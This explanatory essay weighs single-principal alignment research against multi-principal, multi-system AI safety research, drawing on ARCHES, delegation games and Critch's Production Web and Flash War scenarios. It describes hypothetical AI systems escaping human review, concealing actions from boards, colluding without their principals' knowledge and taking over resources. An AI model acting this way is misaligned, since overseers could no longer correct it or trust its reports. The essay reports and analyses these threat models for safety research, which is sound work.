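# Should AI safety research give priority to many principals with many AI systems, or to aligning one AI system with one principal?

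## What do "single/single" and "multi/multi" delegation mean?

AI safety research aims to prevent artificial intelligence from causing harm. Much of the technical work is about making one AI system do what one person intended when they gave it a task. In practice, AI systems also work in teams, serve several people at once, and deal with other people's AI systems. Researchers disagree about how much of the field's effort should go to these situations.

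The terms "single/single" and "multi/multi" come from *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a June 2020 report by Andrew Critch and David Krueger. It classifies the ways people delegate work to AI systems by the number of people and the number of systems. Critch and Krueger observed that technical work on catastrophic risk from AI had dealt mainly with one person and one system, and they thought it wise to study the other cases before society needs the solutions. They did not rank the kinds of research, but Critch did in a November 2020 post.

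### Four kinds of delegation

Delegation here means that people who want something done hand responsibility for it to one or more AI systems. In terms like "single/single" and "multi/multi", the first word refers to the number of people and the second to the number of AI systems. Critch and Krueger suggest remembering the order by the fact that humans came before AI in history. They call the party that delegates the "human stakeholder". Other researchers often say *principal*, an older word from economics and law for the person or institution on whose behalf an agent acts.

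In single/single delegation, for example, a school that needs 200 laptops gives one AI purchasing assistant a budget and a deadline, and the assistant finds and orders them. The main danger is that it buys the wrong laptops, such as the cheapest ones when the school cared about repairs.

In single/multi delegation, the school runs several agents. One collects offers, another reads the contracts and a third pays. All of them work for the school, but the warranty can go unread if each agent does only its own part of the job.

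In multi/single delegation, several principals share one AI system, as when five schools share an assistant to get a bulk discount. One school wants the lowest price and another wants sturdy machines for small children, but the assistant has to place a single order. Someone must decide how much weight to give each school's wishes.

In multi/multi delegation, each school has its own assistant, and the supplier has a sales agent. Even if each assistant serves its school faithfully, the assistants may outbid one another for scarce stock until every school pays more than it would have in a joint order.

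Only those a system acts for count as principals. If the school's assistant haggles by email with a human salesperson, the case is still single/single, because the salesperson is a counterparty. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) covers such cases, such as a procurement agent that negotiates with a vendor for its company. It points out that existing agent benchmarks treat the principal and the conversation partner as one user. An assistant that helped the salesperson would therefore score well on a helpfulness benchmark.

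The common label "multi-agent" also causes confusion, because it refers to the number of AI systems and not to whom they serve. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, built software with teams of nine agents, one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model and working towards one shared goal. That is single/multi delegation, as is any team of agents that one company runs for its own purposes. The teams mostly did worse on safety goals than a single agent with the same job, in large part because the agents kept to their assigned pieces and left faults in the whole system uncorrected. This finding is useful to a company organising its own agents. It is much less informative about what happens when the agents of rival companies meet, since no agent in the experiment had a goal that conflicted with another's.

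### Comprehension, instruction and control

Critch and Krueger hold that any delegation depends on three human abilities. Comprehension is the ability to understand how an AI system works and what it will do. The school has comprehension if it can predict which supplier its assistant will choose. Instruction is the ability to convey to the system what it should do, through code, training data, typed requests or any other channel. Control is the ability to keep or regain command of a situation, especially when comprehension and instruction have failed. The school has some control if it can cancel the assistant's bank card. Critch and Krueger class pulling the plug as control rather than instruction because it overrides every other channel. They define all three as human abilities to keep attention on the people responsible, and so that the definitions don't require regarding AI systems as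 "agents".

Each ability becomes more complicated with more people or more AI systems. The school may want to know how the supplier's sales agent works, but the supplier has reasons to keep that private. Several schools that share an assistant must decide whether any one of them may shut it down or all must agree. A shutdown procedure that is safe for each agent in a team may be unsafe if all of them use it at once. Critch and Krueger compare this to a hospital, where one doctor can stay home sick but the whole staff cannot.

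### When is an institution one principal?

The school in the example counted as one principal, but a school has a head teacher, an IT department and a budget office. Critch and Krueger count an institution as a single stakeholder if it is "sufficiently internally aligned and organized" for an AI system to treat it like one human. They left open how to tell when an institution meets this condition. Whether a group meets it can also change over time. For example, the creators of an AI system may act as one party until the system turns out to be powerful, and then fall out over how to use it.

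Research on shared assistants shows how blurred the line is. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 language models on tasks in which several people instruct the same assistant. In one example a chief executive orders a halt to the development of a new model while an engineer asks to continue it. In another, an engineer and the HR director both ask about salary data that only the director may see. Formally, the assistant should choose the action *a* that maximises the weighted sum

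Σ *wᵢ Uᵢ*(*a*),

where *Uᵢ* measures how well the action serves user *i* and *wᵢ* is that user's priority, subject to rules about rank and access. The models followed instructions substantially worse when users' wishes conflicted, and their protection of private information weakened as conversations went on. Yang and colleagues trace this to training. The usual chat format has one role for "the user", and training on human feedback typically reduces preferences to one score.

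This is multi/single delegation if we count users. But the benchmark fixes each user's weight in advance. In the first task, for example, the higher rank prevails. An organisation with such a rule gives its assistant something close to a single set of preferences, though a complicated one, and obeying the rule perfectly would be much like solving single/single instruction. The five schools have no common boss and no agreed weights, and Yang and colleagues leave that more general problem to future work. A reasonable test is whether some accepted procedure settles disagreements before they reach the AI system. If one does, treating the institution as one principal probably does little harm.

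*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists the developer, the deploying organisation, the operator and the end user as parties that may all have a claim on an agent's behaviour. If the assistant's developer earned a commission from one laptop maker, for example, even the simplest version of the school's purchase would involve a second interested party. Single/single delegation is therefore an idealisation, and it fits best where the other parties' claims are weak or everyone accepts which claims take priority.

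### When do many copies count as one system?

The school's three agents may all be copies of one model. Critch and Krueger use what they call operational separation to decide whether such copies count as one system or several. Roughly, they count several systems when the algorithms run on physically or virtually separate computing units, with fast connections inside each unit and slow ones between units. By this test, Srinivasan and colleagues' nine agents are nine systems. They run on the same model, but each has its own conversation history, and they exchange information only through messages, task assignments and shared files.

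Critch and Krueger advise against calling the whole team a single agent, because that hides the work of dividing up tasks and balancing each unit's independence against the functioning of the group. The drop in safety among the nine-agent teams supports their advice, since the same model behaved differently once the job was split. Their test is still rough, and they acknowledge that copies with small variations may need a notion of identity that is not a plain yes or no.

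Lawyers also need to count AI systems to decide who is liable. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a slow internet connection, enlists agents built on other companies' models, and ends up using a defence contractor's network without permission. Are the original and its copies one agent or eighteen? Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which ties each action to a human principal, from "thick" identity, which picks out stable units with coherent goals that the law could sanction directly. If all eighteen pursued the same goal, a thick count might give one agent, while counting by operational separation would give eighteen.

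Philosophers count AI systems for a third reason, which is to ask where a mind might be. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reviews the candidates that David Chalmers considered, including the model, the physical instance, the virtual instance and the "thread", a series of instances that take over a conversation from one another. Hardware is a poor guide, since one chip can process many conversations at once. A conversation can also pass through several models.

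Counting AI systems by operational separation seems most useful for choosing between kinds of safety research, because misunderstandings arise where information has to pass from one system to another. Whether interests conflict depends on the principals. A thousand copies of a model working for one company are single/multi delegation, while two copies negotiating for a buyer and a seller are multi/multi.

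### Alignment failure and cooperation failure

In the November 2020 post, Critch wrote that AI alignment usually means getting an AI system to try to do, or succeed in doing, what a person or institution wants. Single-principal alignment, the main subject of single/single research, is about getting the system to try. An alignment failure is harm that arises because an AI system does not pursue what its own principal wants. A cooperation failure is harm that arises because parties with different interests miss an outcome they would all prefer, which can happen even if each AI system serves its principal.

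*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) illustrates the difference with two self-driving cars that each choose between a motorway and a beachfront road. The motorway is worth 6 to each car and the beachfront 2. If both cars pick the same road, congestion reduces that value by 3 each on the motorway or 2 each on the beachfront. An alignment failure occurs if a passenger would rather see the sea but their car takes the motorway because its objective differs from the passenger's.

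Now suppose both passengers value the roads exactly as the cars do. If the other car takes the beachfront, a car gets its passenger 6 by taking the motorway and 0 by taking the beachfront. If the other car takes the motorway, the payoffs are 3 for the motorway and 2 for the beachfront. The motorway is better either way, so both cars take it and each passenger gets 3. If the cars had tossed a coin to decide which one took the motorway, each passenger could have expected 4, so both did worse even though each car served its own passenger faithfully.

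Sourbut and colleagues prove that in some games of this type, the only equilibrium (an outcome from which no agent gains by changing its own choice) can leave the principals arbitrarily far below the best they could have had, even though every agent shares its principal's preferences and plays perfectly. The theorem shows that such games exist, but how often real situations resemble them is an empirical question. Sourbut and colleagues also note that both kinds of failure can come from a lack of skill, as when two cars cannot communicate well enough to take different roads. They use "control" for the whole relation between a principal and an agent, a wider meaning than in ARCHES.

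Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, similarly distinguish "vertical" from "horizontal" problems. The relation between an AI system and its principal is vertical, because the principal's wishes take priority. Relations among several principals whose preferences all deserve weight are horizontal. An aligned AI system and its principal have purely common interests, but two principals usually share only some. The school wants a low price and the supplier a high one, but both would rather have a sale than none. Horizontal research therefore deals with bargaining, trust, credible communication and commitment, and it largely takes the parties' preferences as given. Multi/multi delegation involves both kinds of relation, so aligning each AI system with its principal does not solve the horizontal problems.

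The report of June 2020 considered only risks of human extinction. Critch later widened "existential safety" to mean preventing AI from causing human extinction or outcomes of comparable moral weight. Extinction is a practical yardstick when there are many principals. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, an essay about a 2020 podcast interview with Critch, quotes his example of a world in which many AI systems serve many people, and some of those people quickly grow rich while others grow poor. People will argue about whether such systems are "aligned", but they can agree on whether AI led to extinction without settling that argument. Similarly, Critch and Krueger organised their report around delegation because the word still has a clear meaning when principals disagree.

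The expected loss from a failure is its probability multiplied by how bad it would be. For example, using invented numbers, a 10 per cent chance of 1,000 deaths is an expected loss of 100 deaths, and a 1 per cent chance of a million deaths is an expected loss of 10,000.

### Which research belongs to which kind

Critch and Krueger described 29 research directions and assigned each to one kind of delegation. In November 2020 Critch did the same for ten existing research fields and scored them for usefulness and neglect.

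| Kind | Directions in Critch and Krueger | Existing fields listed by Critch |
|---|---|---|
| Zero/single | none | robustness to changed conditions; agent foundations (the theory of what agents are and how they decide) |
| Zero/multi | none | multi-agent reinforcement learning (training several systems that interact) |
| Single/single | 12, including transparency, preference learning and safe shutdown | preference learning; minimising side effects; human–robot interaction; interpretability (making a system's reasoning understandable) |
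| Single/multi | 8, including models of coordination and readable messages between machines | none |
| Multi/single | 5, including help with disagreements among overseers and shared control over whether a system runs | fairness; computational social choice (algorithms for group decisions) |
| Multi/multi | 4, including criteria for outside oversight and equilibria that do not destroy or replace humans | accountability |

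The two "zero" rows cover research that involves no particular human, such as work on whether a system still functions when conditions differ from training. Critch added them in the later post.

The drop from 12 to 4 in the middle column is a poor guide to importance, because Critch and Krueger listed any direction that would help with several kinds of delegation under the earliest one. Critch likewise classified each field by the simplest situation it applies to. He put interpretability under single/single, although he valued it partly because institutions that can see into each other's AI systems may find it easier to cooperate. Critch and Krueger expect results on single/single delegation to help with the other kinds. They also expect the single/single case to be short-lived, because the owners of a powerful system will have reasons to copy and sell it, and outsiders will want a share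 in it.

Later work fits the same scheme. The experiments of Srinivasan and colleagues belong in the single/multi row, where Critch listed no existing field in 2020, and those of Yang and colleagues belong in the multi/single row. The games of Sourbut and colleagues are the simplest form of multi/multi delegation, with exactly one agent for each principal.

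## How could AI systems that each serve their own principal cause a disaster together?

The passengers in the two cars on the motorway lost some speed and comfort. Researchers who want more work on many principals think the same kind of failure could cause human extinction, even after engineers have learned to make an AI system do what its principal wants. They expect powerful AI systems to spread quickly to many principals, whose competition would then do damage that none of them wants.

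### From one principal to many

Critch and Krueger argue that soon after someone works out how to delegate effectively to one powerful AI system, other parties will have reasons to share control of the system or copy its capabilities. They call this expected spread to many principals the multiplicity thesis.

Suppose a laboratory builds an AI system that can run a large company well. Governments, investors and big customers will want a say in how the laboratory uses it. The founders may also fall out, especially if they doubted they would succeed and so never agreed what to do next. Either way, the system now has several principals. The laboratory can also make money by selling copies, and rivals that see what the system can do have commercial and intellectual reasons to build their own. Several principals then have several systems.

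The thesis depends on incentives, so it would fail if something blocked them. An owner might keep the system secret, or use it to stop anyone else from building one. Critch and Krueger don't specify how soon "soon" is. A delay of several years would leave time to study the harder cases, perhaps with the system's help.

On the optimistic view, society doesn't need to prepare before this happens, because people who have reliable single/single tools will manage the rest by ordinary politics. Critch and Krueger cite the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which governments signed in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. They also cite the volunteers who agree on the internet's technical standards without a formal hierarchy.

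The pessimistic view is that powerful tools arrive faster than people learn to use them together. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, competing investors' trading algorithms interacted and made the American stock market plunge suddenly. In the First World War, generals had machine guns and mustard gas but used tactics from an earlier age. Critch and Krueger imagine that, ten years from now, half of humanity can think a thousand times faster than today. Science might advance much faster, but pollution and attempts to seize power might also increase rapidly.

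These analogies differ most in how much time people had to respond. Governments could spend 14 years on the ozone layer because the damage built up slowly, but the flash crash happened too quickly for anyone to negotiate a treaty. Critch and Krueger take the precautionary view that pessimism is useful when it leads people to prevent what they fear, and they don't predict which pattern AI will follow. Their view is a reason to start some multi/multi research early, but it doesn't show how much to do, since the same researchers could be making single systems more reliable.

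### The Production Web

Critch and Krueger's report described the danger in general terms. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells concrete stories in which AI leads to human extinction and no single person, company or AI system is the cause. A multipolar world has several powerful actors instead of one. The main story is called the Production Web.

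1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language skills with planning. Competing software firms turn it into a management assistant, and managers find that it can run their staff for them.
2. Companies that keep human managers fall behind. Management becomes automated in nearly every industry, in some companies up to the chief executive.
3. The most automated companies in construction, materials, property and utilities close deals faster than anyone else, so they trade more and more with each other. With robot-run manufacturers they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it.
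4. Software and robots replace the remaining workers, who leave with generous payments. Goods become very cheap. Banks are too slow for the automated companies, which switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail.
5. Even the boards can't tell whether their companies still serve people or merely appease them. The courts are little help, because competition law looks for harm to consumers and consumers are doing well.
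6. People eventually agree that the companies' goals conflict with human survival. By then the facilities are well defended and everyone depends on them. The companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which matter less to machines, until people can no longer live.

Critch then varies the story. In one version engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another the banks automate themselves to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries relax their rules to attract the new companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries do the same or lose influence. A fast version takes little more than a year. It starts with free bargaining software, which developers use to set up organisations that run without staff. Five of these exist by day 30, and by day 150 they have deals with almost every major company. They win over the public with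 free houses, and in the second year they begin to cover the Earth with factories.

The ending is the same each time, which Critch attributes to what he calls a *robust agent-agnostic process*. He compares it to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. The walk is robust because if one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because it hardly matters who walks in front. In the Production Web, the process is competitive pressure to produce. Whenever a company or country slows down, others take its business, and automation continues.

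Aligning or shutting down one AI system, or one company, would be like persuading one friend to skip the restaurant, and Critch points out that changing the whole group's mind can be easier. He recommends giving AI systems strong preferences against human extinction and also reducing competitive pressure, for example through interactions that reward cooperation. He calls these measures complementary and "arguably necessary". A robust process can also be beneficial. For example, Critch endorses a proposal for companies to compete at supplying regulation, because such a market might keep protecting society whichever company was ahead.

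The story depends heavily on its second step, in which slower companies fall behind. One reader, who assigns the post to everyone they mentor in alignment research, found that step unconvincing. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can turn against automation. The events it describes would then take longer, or stall in some industries. Others object that the software in the story has opaque goals that no board chose, which makes the disaster at least partly an alignment failure.

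### The Flash War

In Critch's other story, two countries each build an AI system to watch the other's weapons, hoping to deter an attack. In one version, each country sets its system to retaliate automatically with total destruction. In the other, human officers read the system's reports but have public orders to retaliate if it reports an attack. One day one country's system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. This happens even in the version with officers, because their orders tell them to act on the report.

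A false alarm starts this war, and Critch acknowledges that more reliable detection would make it less likely. But he considers the threats an equally essential cause. If the two countries had not promised to annihilate each other, the same malfunction might have led to a worried phone call. The Flash War is therefore a mixed case, in which one system fails its own principal and the relationship between the principals turns that error into a catastrophe. Critch adds that a slow war could also kill everyone, but it would leave more time for someone to make peace.

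### Two boards and two obedient AI systems

A simple game based on the second step of the Production Web can show whether competition can do harm when no AI system fails. Companies A and B each have an AI chief executive, and each board must decide whether to keep human review of its AI's decisions. Review is safer but slower. The table gives invented payoffs, with A's first.

| | B keeps review | B drops review |
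|---|---|---|
| **A keeps review** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A drops review** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Board A asks its AI which choice is better for the company. If B keeps review, A gets 3 by keeping it and 4 by dropping it. If B drops review, A gets 1 by keeping it and 2 by dropping it. Dropping review is better for A in both cases, and an honest, obedient AI will tell the board so. B's AI gives its board the same correct advice. Both boards drop review and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had kept it.

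Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Better alignment with each board wouldn't help, because both AI systems already did exactly what their boards wanted. The companies would have been better off with two incompetent advisers who both wrongly recommended keeping review.

A drop from 3 to 2 is not a disaster, but the same kind of game can have arbitrarily large losses. Suppose each company gets 99 if both keep review and 1 if both drop it, while a company that drops it alone gets 100 and leaves the other with 0. Each company still does better by dropping review whatever the other does, since 100 beats 99 and 1 beats 0, so both end up with 1. Sourbut and colleagues use games like this one to prove their theorem about faithful agents. They also prove that agents with almost identical preferences can end up close to the worst result in some games with many options.

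The game leaves out everyone except the two boards. If an unreviewed AI system might cause an accident that kills people elsewhere, those people are not players in the game, though they may lose far more than either company. The game also leaves out contracts. Sourbut and colleagues remark that players with better means of cooperating would not be in a true prisoner's dilemma. Researchers disagree about how often AI systems could provide such means.

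Real markets may have this structure. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theoretic safety tests for AI models, includes a scenario in which two dominant AI suppliers each choose between phasing in automation with job guarantees and automating as fast as possible. A supplier that holds back alone gets its worst outcome, and its rival gets the best. This scenario shows only that researchers find the structure plausible. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) goes further by deriving a similar structure from an economic model in which companies replace workers with AI and the laid-off workers spend less, which reduces sales for every company in the industry.

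For example, suppose two companies share an industry's sales equally, and replacing one worker saves a company 40 but reduces spending in the industry by 60. Each replacement then lowers each company's sales by 30. A company that automates alone gains 40 − 30 = 10, while its rival loses 30. If both automate, each saves 40 but loses 60 in sales, which leaves it 20 worse off than if neither had automated. But a company whose rival has already automated loses 30 if it doesn't automate and only 20 if it does. Each company therefore does better by automating whatever its rival does, so both automate even though they can foresee the loss.

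With these numbers, automation hurts both companies only because the lost spending is larger than the saving. If AI were cheap enough to save 70 per worker, both would gain by automating. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that companies would often still automate too many jobs when some jobs are harder to automate than others. In one illustration, AI costs 30 per cent of the wage, workers spend half their income in the industry, and 30 per cent of lost wages are replaced from other sources. Companies in a very competitive market then automate twice as many jobs as would maximise their combined profits. A monopolist would not, because it bears the whole loss in sales. No AI system malfunctions or disobeys in the model, so it is a fairly clean example of a cooperation failure. However, the damage in the model is lost profits and wages, and the argument that such failures could lead to extinction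 still relies on stories like Critch's.

In these models the principals make the harmful choice themselves. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for AI agents that work across organisations, warns that an agent may bargain in bad faith or tacitly collude without its principal asking for it or knowing. Human markets have the same problems, but an employee usually knows the company's standards and has something to lose by breaking them. If the principal would have objected, the agent's conduct is an alignment failure as well as a harm to others, so such cases are weaker evidence that aligning each system with its own principal would not be enough.

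### What a million operations require

In the November 2020 post, Critch made a different argument, from sheer numbers. Suppose AI systems carry out some kind of operation a million times, a modest number for a world of billions of people. Call an operation safe if it doesn't set off some terrible outcome such as extinction. If each operation is safe with probability *p*, and the operations are independent, then all of them are safe with probability *p* multiplied by itself a million times. Critch calculated that *p* must be about 99.99994 per cent for even a 55 per cent chance that nothing goes wrong:

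(1 − 0.0000006)^1,000,000 ≈ e^(−0.6) ≈ 0.55

Small changes in *p* matter a great deal:

| Safety of each operation | Chance that all million are safe |
|---|---|
| 99.99% | practically zero |
| 99.9999% | 37% |
| 99.99994% | 55% |
| 99.999999% | 99% |

Critch used this calculation to explain why researchers should understand the basic behaviour of agents very well before society runs huge numbers of them. It is at least as good an argument for single/single research. Increasing the safety of each operation from 99.9999 to 99.999999 per cent raises the chance that all million are safe from 37 to 99 per cent, and making individual systems more reliable is one way to achieve this. The calculation doesn't depend on the number of principals, since one company could carry out all million operations.

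The number of principals matters more for harm that adds up. Critch also considers pollution, resource use and other damage that accumulates. If society can bear 100 units in total, a million operations can cause no more than 0.0001 units each on average. (The post gives 0.00001, apparently a slip.) Each system can work perfectly and serve its principal well, and the total can still exceed the limit. Somebody has to set the total and divide it among the principals, and making the individual systems more reliable doesn't do that.

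Real operations are also not independent. A million copies of one model share its flaws, so they may all be safe or all fail in the same situation. For a given *p*, this makes a perfect record more likely, but it also means that any failure could be widespread. Interaction can also magnify small errors. Sourbut and colleagues prove that some games have the best possible outcome if every agent plays perfectly, but nearly the worst if each makes even tiny mistakes. Where real situations resemble those games, avoiding disaster requires both reliable individual systems and good arrangements between them.

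### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), including Krueger, extended the case from companies to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They first ask why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. They attribute this partly to elections and consumer choice, but more to the fact that these institutions need people to function. In the United States, consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending in the economy, and labour has received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police, who could refuse an order.

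AI that can do this work would weaken that dependence. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens because they don't need the citizens' taxes. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might have as little reason to listen to voters. Companies would contribute under the same pressure as in the two-board game, because those that insist on strict human oversight would lose business to those that give it up.

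Kulveit and colleagues think that relying on one institution to correct another, such as governments to restrain companies, could backfire. If governments tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, people have money again but depend on a state that no longer relies on them. Companies could also spend their growing wealth on lobbying and shaping public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues write that all this can happen while each AI system successfully follows the goals it was given.

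Kulveit and colleagues reach a conclusion close to Critch's, but unlike Critch, they apply the word "alignment" to societies as well as to AI systems, so an economy can be misaligned even when every AI system in it is aligned. Critch's stories end in extinction, whereas Kulveit and colleagues would count a permanent loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe even without extinction. They also describe milder stages in which people stay rich but decide less and less. Critch considers the problems in the stories tractable. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring human influence, taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight of critical decisions, but they write that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the loss of human influence.

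They also describe a different kind of conflict, in which some parties gain from the bad outcome. In the two-board game, both boards would gladly sign an enforceable agreement to keep review, but rulers who no longer need their citizens may be content and would have no reason to sign one. This isn't a cooperation failure, so research on bargaining and trust between AI systems would do little about it. Constitutional limits and other ways of protecting people who have lost their bargaining power seem more relevant.

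Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse and little resistance, whereas real societies argue, organise and fight over new technology. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but answer that economic power would influence politics and culture in the companies' favour. Jedlička seems right that this dismisses resistance too quickly, since losing jobs and influence tends to mobilise people. But resistance may not make the transition safe. Jedlička thinks the expectation that very powerful AI is coming could itself cause severe social upheaval, much as a rumour can bring down a sound bank.

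### "Alignment does not compose"

Großmann (2026) presents the most recent and most sweeping version of the argument in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. He claims that human values don't provide a single fixed target for alignment, that nobody can guarantee in general that a complex system meets whatever target we choose, and that meeting it would not make society safe. The third claim restates Critch's case. Großmann writes that alignment "does not compose", meaning that putting aligned parts together does not guarantee an aligned whole. If a model's alignment is supposed to show that it is safe to deploy, that alignment has to hold when the model interacts with other aligned models. If the group needs its own test, the guarantee for each model does not extend to the group. The same problem arises when the group interacts with companies, courts and governments, so each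 level needs its own work.

The two-board game confirms this logically, since both AI systems are aligned and the result is bad for both principals. It doesn't show that aligned systems usually produce bad results together. They may well produce good ones when their principals want the same thing and the systems can communicate. Großmann cites several experiments in which groups of agents behaved worse than their members, but he acknowledges that none of them established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned.

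Two of his examples involve only one principal and one AI system, and the victims are third parties. In one, a police force uses software to decide where to patrol. More patrols in a district find more crime there, the software learns from those records, and it sends still more patrols. In the other, hackers give up on an unfamiliar system, but then an AI assistant explains its design and helps them adapt their code. Each answer is harmless on its own. These examples support research on how AI affects people other than its principals, whether there is one principal or many.

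Critch and Großmann disagree most about single/single research itself. Critch calls it a good first step towards the harder cases but objects to stopping there. Großmann doubts that the first step can ever be complete, partly because even very rare failures add up over millions of uses, a point close to Critch's arithmetic. He adds that a system able to copy itself could spread a single failure, and that competition may favour systems whose behaviour has drifted from what people intended. He therefore wants money spent on making institutions more resilient without waiting for alignment to be solved. If he is right about reliability, the choice between single/single and multi/multi research is less stark than it looks, because societies would need protection from unreliable systems as well as from reliable ones that compete.

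## Would such AI systems strike deals that prevent the disaster?

The two boards in the game each get 2 instead of 3 because neither can hold the other to a promise to keep human review. An AI system that can run a large company may also be able to foresee that loss and negotiate to avoid it. Several researchers raised this objection in 2021, in the comments under *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the post that tells the Production Web and Flash War stories. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, and Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI systems on human feedback, thought the AI systems in the Production Web were simply misaligned. Carl Shulman, who studies catastrophic risks from AI, thought that loyal AI advisers would warn governments in time.

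### Are the AI systems in the Production Web misaligned?

Kosoy wrote that the management assistants in the story don't pursue their users' goals, so the story describes an ordinary alignment failure. Christiano asked Critch to explain the individual decisions in it. He argued that an aligned company would also automate fully, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as it could, but its AI would still care what the shareholders wanted done with the proceeds. If food or oxygen ran short, the AI would work as hard to secure them as it had worked to build factories. He couldn't see where the shareholders' interests dropped out.

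Critch replied that Christiano treated alignment as a yes-or-no property, while he meant a matter of degree. A company could lose alignment gradually, with its board's consent:

1. At first the AI chief executive meets the board regularly, and the board corrects its course.
2. The board decides that the meetings make the company slow and tells the AI to act without them more and more often.
3. The AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely. The board tells it to go ahead, because "done is better than perfect".
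4. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but neither the boards nor their AI systems manage to agree on it.

Critch called this AI highly aligned, since it follows instructions and is honest about the consequences. He blamed the damage on the boards' failure to bargain with each other. Christiano replied that an AI that keeps its principal happy from day to day while drifting away from what the principal really wants is a standard example of misalignment. He thought the same thing would happen if researchers made no progress on alignment and companies put existing AI in charge.

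Suppose that after a year without meetings the board wants to resume them, and the AI has meanwhile sold some farmland that the board would have kept. If the AI reports the sale and goes back to weekly meetings when told to, the board has suffered a loss it knowingly risked because of pressure from rivals. If the AI hides the sale or ignores the order, it is misaligned by anyone's definition. The Production Web ends with companies that defend their facilities against people and use up the oxygen. No board would want that, and an AI that still answered to its board would stop. Christiano and Kosoy therefore seem right that the final stage involves misalignment, and Critch seems right that competition explains the early stage. A disaster with no misalignment would require every board to find that stopping alone was useless, and all of them to fail to agree to stop together even when their own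 lives were at stake.

Small departures from perfect alignment can be dangerous when many systems compete. One commenter imagined systems whose objective gives 90% of its weight to human values and 10% to control of resources. Suppose, with invented numbers, that seizing a resource gives a system 10 units of control and harms humanity by 1 unit. The system seizes the resource because, by its own objective, it gains 0.1 × 10 = 1 and loses 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. If ten systems do this, humanity loses 10 units and each system gains 1 and loses 9, so all ten would have preferred that nobody seized anything.

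Either kind of research could help. The ten systems could agree to hold back. Slightly better training would also be enough, because a system with 95 parts human values and 5 parts control would weigh a gain of only 0.5 against a loss of 0.95. The commenter doubted that very capable systems would fail to reach a deal, since a system that bargains badly would also be bad at acquiring resources.

Another commenter suspected that the two sides disagreed about how hard the board meetings are. If a few people can check the AI in a couple of days, an AI that skips the check starts out only slightly misaligned. If checking takes a large part of the effort spent on training, the case looks much more like ordinary misalignment.

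Christiano then published a similar story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, in which alignment is somewhat harder than he expected and society handles AI more competently than he expected. ("Outer" alignment concerns whether a system's training objective is what people actually want.) A reader who compared the stories thought that solving either alignment or coordination would make both implausible. If so, the stories can't show which problem deserves more work.

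### How quickly does competition wear down human values?

Critch also feared that organisations with no aim except acquiring more would outgrow those that spend resources on things people value. Christiano answered that this would happen far too slowly to matter. In his example, one person saves 95 per cent in an economy where the average saving rate is 99 per cent. He estimated that this person's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

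The fall is smaller if wealth grows at a rate proportional to saving. The economy grows by a factor of 10⁴ while the person's wealth grows by

10^(4 × 95/99) ≈ 6,900.

The person's share is therefore 6,900/10,000, or about 0.69 of what it was at the start. It would fall to half only after the economy had grown about 28 million-fold. Christiano's own example supports him better than he thought. But the result depends heavily on how much people save:

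| Saving rate (average is 99%) | Growth in own wealth | Share compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6,900-fold | 69% |
| 90% | 4,300-fold | 43% |
| 50% | 105-fold | 1% |
| 25% | 10-fold | 0.1% |

Christiano estimated the worldwide saving rate at 25 per cent. People who kept to that rate among near-perfect savers would become ten times richer but lose almost all of their share of the world's wealth. He thought they wouldn't need to save so little, because a small part of humanity's initial wealth could pay for a rapidly rising quality of life for everyone. Taxes also move money from high savers to low savers.

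He added that people lose property much faster through war than through differences in saving. But the two dangers are connected, because a group with a thousandth of its former share may be rich and still unable to defend what it owns.

The calculation also assumes that everyone earns the same return on their savings. But Critch's companies differ in speed, because some keep human oversight and others don't. If oversight made a company grow half as fast as the economy, the company would grow 100-fold while the economy grew 10,000-fold, and its share of the economy would fall to 1 per cent of what it had been. So the argument depends on how much it costs to keep AI systems answerable to people. Christiano thought this cost was very low unless alignment turned out to be hard, and he considered alignment work the easiest way to reduce it. Critch expected the cost of coordination to be high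 as well.

Christiano also found it implausible that keeping the environment fit for people would become very expensive. Others have since argued that in an all-out race, heat from energy production could change the climate so much that people would need huge shelters to survive.

Critch explained where the advantage might come from by describing two cultures that both want to preserve human values. A subculture that cares only about efficient business grows within one of them. The change is too gradual to prompt the two cultures' leaders to meet and regulate it. The first culture becomes more productive and starts to threaten the second, which responds by letting a similar subculture grow. The two subcultures work together better than the cultures do, because it is easier to agree on "produce more" than on something as complicated as human flourishing.

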